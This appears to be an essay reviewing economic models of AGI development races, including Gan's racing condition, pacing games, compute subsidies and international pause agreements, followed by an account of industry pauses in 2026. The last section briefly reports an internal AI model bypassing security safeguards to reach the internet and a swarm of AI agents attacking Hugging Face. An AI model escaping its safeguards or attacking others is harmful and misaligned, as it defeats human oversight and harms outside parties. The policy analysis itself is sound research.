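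Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival date forward, but whether it raises or lowers conditional doom risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because the firms can then do safety work alongside development. Limiting computing power in an industry with few firms could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. In some circumstances, a cautious public project could also help by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to take more care.

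### Gan's racing condition

Gan quantifies a race in months and probabilities by giving each of N developers its own copy of the takeoff model. Each developer has its own growing stock of compute, gives safety research the usual 5 percent and chooses one constant research share x for the whole period. A catastrophe at any developer ruins all of them. When all developers choose the same share, each one's research causes 1/N of the industry's hazard, so cumulative hazard is H(x), as it was for a single developer.

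If there is no catastrophe, every developer ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Developer i completes takeoff at date Tᵢ and wins the prize with probability

Pᵢ = e^(−kTᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(−kTⱼ).

The sum runs over all developers, and k is the reward for arriving early. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a given rival by e^k. Developers discount the future at rate r per month, so each one maximizes

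(probability of no catastrophe) · e^(−rTᵢ) · (B + ΠPᵢ).

Suppose all developers are equally close to finishing and one considers finishing a month later. The delay would change three things, each measured as a fraction of that developer's expected payoff.

1. Industry hazard falls by V/N, where V is the value of a month of delay for the whole industry. Only one developer in N has slowed down.
2. The payoff comes a month later, which costs r.
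3. The developer's chance of winning falls by k(N − 1)/N². Multiplying this by Π and dividing by the expected stake B + Π/N gives a loss of k(N − 1)q/N, where q = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of what all the developers together have at stake.

The delay is worthwhile if V/N is greater than r + k(N − 1)q/N. Multiplying by N gives the racing condition:

V > Nr + k(N − 1)q.

A common rule sets the same research share for every developer. All of them then finish a month later, so the full V counts and no developer's odds change. Delay is worthwhile as long as V > r.

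Gan uses three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month (3 percent a year), k = 0.075 and q = 0.5. With these values, a racing developer accepts a month of delay only if it removes at least 8.3 percent (0.083) of cumulative hazard, compared with 0.25 percent under the common rule. Of the 8.3 points, 0.25 come from discounting, 0.5 from the developer ignoring the protection its delay gives the other two, and 7.5 from the prize.

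| Who sets the research share | What a month of delay must be worth | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing developers that also count the protection of their rivals | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Separate developers, with no reward for arriving early | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
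| A common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months of delay | Set by the deadline | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt. This common rule maximizes the developers' joint payoff, not the welfare of society as a whole. It leaves out what customers would gain from better AI, which would favor a faster pace, and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe, which would favor a slower one.

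The 69 months also depend on no foreign rival catching up. If the rule can delay completion by at most a year, as in Gan's other calculations, it lowers the risk by 28 points instead of 69. So in this model, getting most of the benefit of domestic coordination takes more time than the AI Futures Project thinks the United States has.

### How much of the gap comes from the prize

Gan claims that competition for the reward for early arrival explains most of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. Removing that reward lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap. If developers then also count the protection of their rivals, the risk falls to 6 percent.

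The contest looks much less important when the two changes are made in the opposite order. If each developer first counts the protection of its rivals, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the original gap. Gan reports the contest's share under both orders and the average of the two, 65 percent.

The order of removal matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that ignores the protection its rivals receive counts only a third of the hazard it removes, since it has two rivals. Every private reason for speed, including the prize, then weighs three times as much. The racing requirement of 8.25 percent is three times 2.75 percent. Removing either force also removes much of the other's effect, so neither order gives the one correct way to divide the total effect between them. "Over ninety percent" is a fair summary only for a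 policy that would abolish the contest and change nothing else.

A deeper problem with the claim is that Gan chose k so that three racing developers would put 50 percent of compute into research, rather than measuring it. At that share, a month of delay is worth 8.3 percent. The other two terms in the racing condition supply 0.75 points, so the contest has to supply the rest. k also includes any other reason developers might work this fast. Gan acknowledges that the 50 percent target largely determines this part of the result. The result does show that discounting and indifference to rivals can't explain such a pace by themselves, provided the developers believe that full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

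They may not believe that. The next table shows the results when Gan refits the model to a lower risk, still assuming that racing developers choose a 50 percent research share.

| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| What a month of delay must be worth to a racing developer | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Gap closed by removing the contest first | 91% | 69% |
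| Gap closed by removing the contest second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

When developers put the risk at 25 percent, competition accounts on average for less than half of the gap. At about 12 percent it accounts for none of it, because a month of delay when research gets 50 percent of compute is then worth only 0.75 percent. Developers with risk estimates below that level would give research at least half of their compute even with no prize for speed. The median estimates of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers are below 12 percent, although those surveys don't ask about a full-speed takeoff. Fast development in the real world is therefore weak evidence of strong competition, since low estimates of the risk would produce the same pace.

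Evidence about the contest would have to come from another source, such as the market share AI companies have gained from past head starts. At the fitted k, a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. A developer one year ahead of two level rivals then has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level. The outcome of the race is very sensitive to k. If k is half as large, a year's lead multiplies the odds by only 1.6, and developers choose a research share of 8 percent. Takeoff then lasts 29 months and the risk is 49 percent. If k is twice as large, developers put all the compute they can into research, finish in under 15 months and face a risk of 81 percent.

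The equilibrium share also depends on the speed of takeoff. At the original k, developers facing a 9-month takeoff choose the maximum share of 95 percent and finish in seven months, because a month of delay is worth less when takeoff is fast. With a 36-month takeoff, they slow down to a 33 percent share and take 39 months. When the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of k makes 50 percent the equilibrium share.

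Ideal open source would remove both forces. If every developer published each capability result immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would hasten both its rivals' progress and the danger. Gan shows that each developer would then slow down until V = r, as under a common rule. In practice, developers publish late and keep some research secret, which restores part of the competition. Publication also helps foreign rivals, an effect the model leaves out.

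### Two developers or five

The same formula gives the effect of the number of developers. In the table, k stays at 0.075 and the prize stays at three times the value of one developer's business.

| Developers | What a month of delay must be worth | Research share | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
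| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With each additional developer, every developer causes a smaller share of the industry's hazard and has one more rival whose prize it can take. A fifth developer has no further effect, because research already receives its maximum share with four.

These numbers are based on the assumption that adding developers does not raise the total hazard at a given research share. If each developer's research instead carries the same hazard regardless of the number of rivals, the requirement peaks at three developers. It is 7.5 percent for two, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Five developers would then race at the same pace as two, but with two and a half times the total hazard. When Gan fixes the hazard per developer, total risk rises with every developer added, up to five.

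The result agrees with that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, even though they divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, while each new developer in Gan's game brings its own compute. A merger in Gan's game therefore also removes one developer's compute from the industry, which a real merger might not do.

Adding competitors does not increase the danger in every model. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. In equilibrium they all choose the same level of activity, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels can be equilibria. The danger arises once there are two players, but adding more makes them less reckless. Merging five players into two would therefore do harm, although merging two into one would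 remove the source of the danger. Results across models are much more consistent about having a single developer than about how many competitors are safest when there must be more than one.

### When developers can pace themselves

The developers in Gan's model choose a research share once and never respond to each other, so they can slow down together only if someone imposes a rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two profit-seeking firms could slow down together without a rule if each can see what the other is doing and change its speed at any time.

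A firm's speed lies between 0 and 1. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any moment. Until then, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival at A₂ earns profits of

e^(αA₁ − βA₂),

with α greater than β, so progress by both firms makes both richer. They race if both move at speed 1 and pace themselves if both advance along the threshold at speed g.

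In the simplest version, the disaster rate above the threshold is a constant h. Fudenberg and Koh find three cases.

| Disaster rate above the threshold | Range when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 | What the firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Race, and permanent pacing is impossible |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Race or pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pace, and a race in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium |

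The lower limit on the disaster rate is the extra profit growth that two firms get from racing together instead of pacing. If the disaster rate is below this, both prefer to race, and no threat could stop them. The upper limit is the growth a leader gives up by keeping to the threshold while its rival catches up at full speed. If the disaster rate is above this, the leader does better by slowing down for a while, even though the rival won't.

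Between the limits, two identical pairs of firms facing the same danger can behave in opposite ways, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example, a leader would earn 0.3448 per unit of its current profits by racing on and 0.3396 by waiting for a rival that never slows down. The difference is only 1.5 percent, but it is enough to keep the race going. If the leader expected the rival to pace after catching up, it would wait.

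Two firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one stops pacing. The threat works as long as both prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing. Patience also helps, because the disaster rate may rise as a race goes on, and patient firms give later dangers more weight. Faster safety progress helps too, and raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the limits in the table to 0.1 and 0.2.

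Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its model, a time L later, the firm can race unnoticed and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts. With the numbers from the table and a discount rate of 3, pacing survives lags of up to 0.09 units of time if the disaster rate is 0.6, and up to 0.61 if it is 0.9. Above a disaster rate of 1, pacing survives any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators follow their internal research.

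This reverses the finding of Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. Those teams choose their safety levels only once, so information only helps them see when a risk could succeed. Firms that can respond to each other need information to check whether their rivals are keeping to the pace. Their situation seems closer to that of the AI industry, where development takes years and companies release models often.

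The two firms may not be looking for the safest arrangement, though. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in part of the middle range, both can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. The pacing strategy also has to start while the gap is small. Firms that follow it but begin too far above the threshold keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and staying exposed for too long.

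## How rivals respond to added safety and to restraint

In Gan's race model, a developer accepts another month of delay only if it removes at least 0.083 of cumulative hazard. Safety research changes how much hazard a month of delay removes, so it also changes how fast developers choose to go.

### When safety research speeds up the race

Suppose safety research becomes a quarter more productive at all three developers. If each kept giving half of its compute to capability research, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But another month of delay now reduces risk by less, while the prize for arriving early is as large as before. Gan finds that the developers therefore raise the share of compute they give to capability research to 61 percent, and risk falls only to 66 percent. Takeoff ends about a month sooner, according to the formula for completion dates.

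| Productivity of safety research, compared with the baseline | Risk if research keeps 50% of compute | Research share that racing developers choose | Risk at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% |

In the last three rows, developers cancel 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain by racing faster. A funder who evaluates a safety grant with the arrival date fixed would expect the first of these improvements to cut risk by 12 points, but it cuts risk by about 9. Each point of risk reduction costs about a third more than the funder thinks. The research in this example has no spillovers, and AI arrives sooner only because the developers respond to the lower danger.

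A calculation with a fixed arrival date can also understate the benefit of more productive safety research. If this research is three quarters as productive as in the baseline, developers learn too little in a month to make waiting worthwhile, and they race at the maximum share, 95 percent. Raising productivity to the baseline lowers that share to 50 percent. Risk then falls by 14 points, compared with 8 if the share had stayed at 95 percent, so the fixed-date calculation would leave out almost half of the benefit. The lower productivity corresponds to a guess that a 12-month pause would leave a 60 percent risk, compared with 40 percent in the baseline. Nobody knows which guess is closer, so even the direction of the error is uncertain.

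Gan also tests a rule that makes every developer give 25 percent of its compute to safety. Developers respond by putting the other 75 percent into capability research, and risk falls to 53.6 percent, compared with about 46 percent if their pace had not changed. This response leaves no compute to serve customers, which is possible only because developers in Gan's model earn no money from customers during takeoff. Real developers need that revenue, so they would probably speed up less.

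The response also depends on whether developers believe speed is dangerous. A developer that doesn't has no reason to go faster when the danger falls, so the grant keeps its full value. On the other hand, Gan fixes the safety share, so developers can't use outside funding as an excuse to cut their own safety work, as real developers might.

### When one developer slows down

Suppose one developer commits to a lower research share and its rivals choose their best response. The slowdown makes a catastrophe less likely for everyone. In Gan's model, the lower risk alone doesn't change the rivals' pace, because it raises their expected payoff by the same proportion whether they go fast or slow. They respond only to the change in their chance of winning the prize.

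Let p be a developer's chance of winning, Π the prize, B the business it keeps either way, and k the reward for arriving early. Finishing a month sooner raises the developer's expected payoff, through the prize, by the fraction

k · Πp(1 − p) / (B + Πp).

When one developer holds back, p rises for the others. A chance closer to one half is easier to shift, which is a reason to speed up. But the rivals also expect a larger payoff already, so any further gain is a smaller fraction of it. Starting from a level race among N developers, a little restraint makes rivals slow down if

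Π/B > N(N − 2),

and speed up if Π/B is smaller. With two developers, the rival always slows. With four, it slows only if the prize is worth more than eight times one developer's business. Gan's baseline has three developers and a prize worth three times the business, which is exactly the boundary, so rivals don't respond to a small amount of restraint.

Rivals do respond to a large amount of restraint. If one of the three developers almost drops out of the contest, each rival's chance of winning rises from a third to nearly a half, and the prize rewards speed about 10 percent less. The table compares one developer's restraint with a rule that sets the same research share for all three.

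| Research share of the restrained developer | Research share its rivals choose | Risk | Risk under a common rule | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the fall in the first row comes from the restrained developer itself. If its rivals had kept their research share at 50 percent, risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent.

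A promise by all three developers to slow down to 0.06 percent would not hold in this model. At that pace, a month of delay removes only 0.0025 of cumulative hazard, so each developer would gain by breaking the promise. Unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, Gan's developers also can't respond when a rival breaks the promise.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that restraint can also influence rivals in ways unrelated to the odds of winning. He calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Other companies can adopt published safety methods, and they compete for staff who care about safety. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

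This is one executive's account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that rivals can copy without losing much time. It is less convincing for slowing down, because a rival that doesn't slow down too gets ahead. Amodei also accepts that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their safety. Since Amodei grants that a company can have some of this influence without leading, Mowshowitz doubts that running both races is worthwhile.

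### Publishing every capability result

If Gan's developers published every capability finding immediately, they would slow to the pace of a common rule. They would all work from one shared frontier, whose progress depends on their average research share. When one of N developers does more research, the arrival date and the total hazard each change by 1/N as much as they would if everyone did more. The developer weighs these two changes against each other, so the 1/N cancels and the trade-off is the same as under a common rule. The extra research also doesn't change anyone's odds of winning.

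Real releases fall short of this, partly because they come late. If developers publish six months late, one can be up to six months ahead of a rival, which multiplies its odds against that rival by about 1.6 at Gan's fitted k. Rules that only reveal how much compute goes to safety would not have the same effect, because they give rivals no capability findings.

By using the average research share, Gan also assumes that three developers who pool their findings advance no faster than one working alone. In practice, pooling would save them from repeating each other's work, so it could make AI arrive sooner if publication were too slow or incomplete to remove the race.

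### Dearer compute and safety subsidies

Governments can also make speed or safety more or less expensive. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) study competitors who buy compute and decide how much to spend on safety. When the competitors are alike, a higher compute price makes them safer if and only if performance scales faster than safety. Roughly, this is because everyone buys less compute when the price rises. If performance then falls by more than safety, the systems are better protected for their level of performance. If safety falls by more, a tax on chips could make AI more dangerous even while delaying it.

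A government can make the probability of disaster as low as it likes by giving a single developer a large enough subsidy. The effect of a smaller subsidy depends more on which developer receives it. Jensen and colleagues find that it usually helps to subsidize a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, meaning that it believes safety is much harder to achieve. Subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often reduces safety. They also find that subsidizing the more productive developer is often better than giving the same subsidy to a less productive one, though a small productivity advantage may not be enough.

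These results are a warning against supporting whichever company seems slightly more careful. But they don't give a date for AI's arrival, so it's hard to compare a subsidy with a month of delay.

### Rivalry between countries

A common rule in one country binds only the developers there. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign follower that starts six months behind the leader. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. This learning closes 10.6 percent of the remaining capability gap each month and at first provides 81 percent of the follower's progress.

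If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it. With own research at a constant speed a, a gap G, and a fraction δ of the gap closed by learning each month, the follower catches up after

(1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a)

months. In the full model, where the follower's own research speeds up, Gan chooses the inputs so that catching up takes 12 months, following the AI Futures Project. So the leader can pause for twice as long as its six-month lead suggests, but no longer. The common rule that gives capability research 0.06 percent of compute would let the follower overtake after about 14 months.

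Domestic rules can raise global risk if the follower keeps racing. When both countries race at full speed, global risk is 80 percent. A cap on monthly hazard lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent, but raises global risk to 97 percent. A rule that makes developers use older models for research raises global risk to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader late in takeoff, when the follower can catch up by building very capable AI of its own. Requiring minimum shares of compute, 5 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety, spreads the delay more evenly and lowers global risk to 41 percent. These results are a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's preference for a risk cap, at least if no foreign government agrees to slow down too.

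A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers global risk to 29 percent, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27 percent. But a joint pause can last longer, and a two-year one would lower the risk to 7 percent. These figures assume that the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger in both. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes too, the two-year joint pause leaves a 79 percent risk.

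Would both countries keep such an agreement? In Gan's example, each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if the rival discovers the advance and restarts. Let monitoring uncover a secret advance at a rate of m per month, and let w be the number of months in which the rival can still respond. Cheating doesn't pay if

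3.2 · e^(−mw) + 1.0 · (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

which requires mw to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m can be at most 0.056. The two conditions together require a response window of at least 6.9 months.

But compute keeps growing during the pause. A secret program that starts later has more chips, so it needs less time to catch up. The window shrinks from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, even though neither country's AI has advanced. It becomes too short in month 18.9.

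| Change to the example | When the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | Until month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Until month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Until month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Until month 10.9 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | Until month 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
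| Risks come from the takeoff model | From month 6.1 to month 10.4 |

Matching the leader's safety research helps because it makes the joint pause safer, which gives both countries more to lose by cheating. In the last row, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused than respond to a secret advance, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After six months of safety research, the leader's threat to restart becomes believable.

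The dates deserve little trust because, as Gan states, no evidence guides the values countries place on survival and control. The example also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the same calibration, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still finishes takeoff first after its planned restart in month 36. It seems safer to conclude that an agreement that freezes AI capability but lets chips accumulate needs more monitoring every year, and that limits on new chips would therefore help it last. The AI Futures Project's own plan for a US–China agreement includes a five-year pause, much longer than any of the periods in the table.

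### The pauses of 2026

Several developers slowed down in 2026 although no rule required it. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag, but noted that no formal agreement existed. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of its internal models bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet.

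The same month, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for outside evaluators inside every leading company, speed limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time for alignment. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

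On November 30, Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January at the earliest. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to improve its successors. The AI Futures Project's version of this rule would make companies wait nine months. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller experiments continued and Amodei would extend the delay if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January.

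Gan's equations suggest that such a pause achieves little if only one developer makes it. Suppose takeoff had just begun and one of three developers stopped for six weeks, then resumed its old path, while its rivals carried on. Risk would fall from 75 to about 74 percent, and the paused developer's chance of winning the prize would fall from 33 to 31 percent. If all three stopped, risk would fall to about 71 percent.

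Rivals responded to Anthropic publicly. Hours after its announcement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* quotes OpenAI's argument that shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind. But neither this proposal nor the September endorsements show whether any developer changed its research share.

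The pauses are also poor evidence about how developers respond to each other, because the developers were all watching the same events. Amodei's reasons for slowing were the growing use of AI to build better AI and the July attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If such events convince every developer that AI is more dangerous, a month of delay becomes more valuable to each of them, and all may slow down even if no one's restraint influences anyone else. Gan's model allows for this, so the pauses don't refute it.

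The companies' statements fit the model's account of incentives fairly well. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it didn't know whether rivals followed comparable standards. OpenAI also decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. This would show rivals its progress without revealing its methods, which could help companies check each other's pace but wouldn't end the race. Amodei concluded that only a law could ensure that most companies comply.

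Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is not such a law. It has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so Gan predicts that it will not slow the race. Even if the audits led every developer to give safety a quarter of its compute, risk would fall only to the 53.6 percent calculated above, compared with 4.1 percent if a common rule also set the pace.

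This prediction may be too pessimistic about audits, since outside evaluators could help companies watch each other's pace, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results or call for auditors to report how fast a company is moving.

Companies that tried to agree on a pace among themselves might also break competition law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants governments to help organize these talks and grant limited antitrust exemptions for safety. Gan notes that US authorities already judge some joint research and standard-setting case by case, and would separate agreements on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output.
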